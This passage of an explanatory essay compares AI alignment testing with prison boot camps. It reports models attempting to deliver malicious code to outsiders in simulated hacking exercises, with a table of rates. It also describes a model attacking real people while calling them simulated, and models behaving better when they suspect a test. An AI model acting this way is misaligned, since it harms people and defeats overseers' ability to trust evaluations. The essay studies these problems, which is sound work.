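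Boot camp inmates also gave better answers on attitude questionnaires but did not reoffend less after release. A person or a model can express a value when asked about it and still not apply it when busy with something else. The evidence for models is cleaner in one respect, because researchers can restart the same model from the same point many times and change one thing. No subjects drop out, and selection can't explain differences between the runs in which researchers question the model and those in which they let it act.

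The case also shows the limits of the earlier remedies. Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic had used their techniques on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, so Mythos 5 presumably had that training too. They had warned that the techniques would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a similar problem here, that training had favoured reasoning that helps complete a task, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

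### Can good conduct during a test be trusted?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
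| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate can have causes other than good character. GPT-5.5 made no attempts, but mostly because it expected them to be impractical, much as an inmate might commit no burglaries because the camp has no houses. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before the exercise ended, so its rate might have been higher in a longer test.

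Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 and gave the right reasons for stopping. But they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better character and how much from better recognition of tests.

A model that notices it is being tested may behave well because of the test, or it might have behaved well anyway. Prison staff have the same difficulty judging inmates who keep the rules while someone is watching. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would not settle the question, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ from the others, and a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

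Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful if it believed the people involved were real, and 32 percent would then be an overestimate. But the July incident shows that a model can attack real people while describing them as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad conduct seriously even when a model says nothing around it is real.

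One way to get better evidence is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage. They also found that the models could not reliably distinguish test material from records of real use, which makes the result more believable, but the test covered only one kind of misconduct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes, and the possibility that some misconduct appears only in particular circumstances and is harder to find than expected.

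### Where the comparison with people stops

An inmate who pretends to have reformed has an obvious motive. If a model behaves differently in a test, that alone doesn't show that it has a comparable motive. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias in Mythos 5's reasoning probably served to complete its task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. Outward compliance is therefore a useful description of how models behave, but it is less certain that it explains why.

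The other main difference is that a former inmate may return to old habits over months of ordinary life, whereas a developer can undo a model's training with more training. Zhao and colleagues took a small model that refused every harmful request in their test and trained it on examples of accepting such requests, after which it accepted every request in the test. When they added an instruction to refuse, it still accepted 26 percent, while the original model with the same instruction accepted none.

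In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning. But that stage rewarded harmless behaviour too, so it was more like the aftercare that follows a resocialization program than a return to the person's old surroundings.
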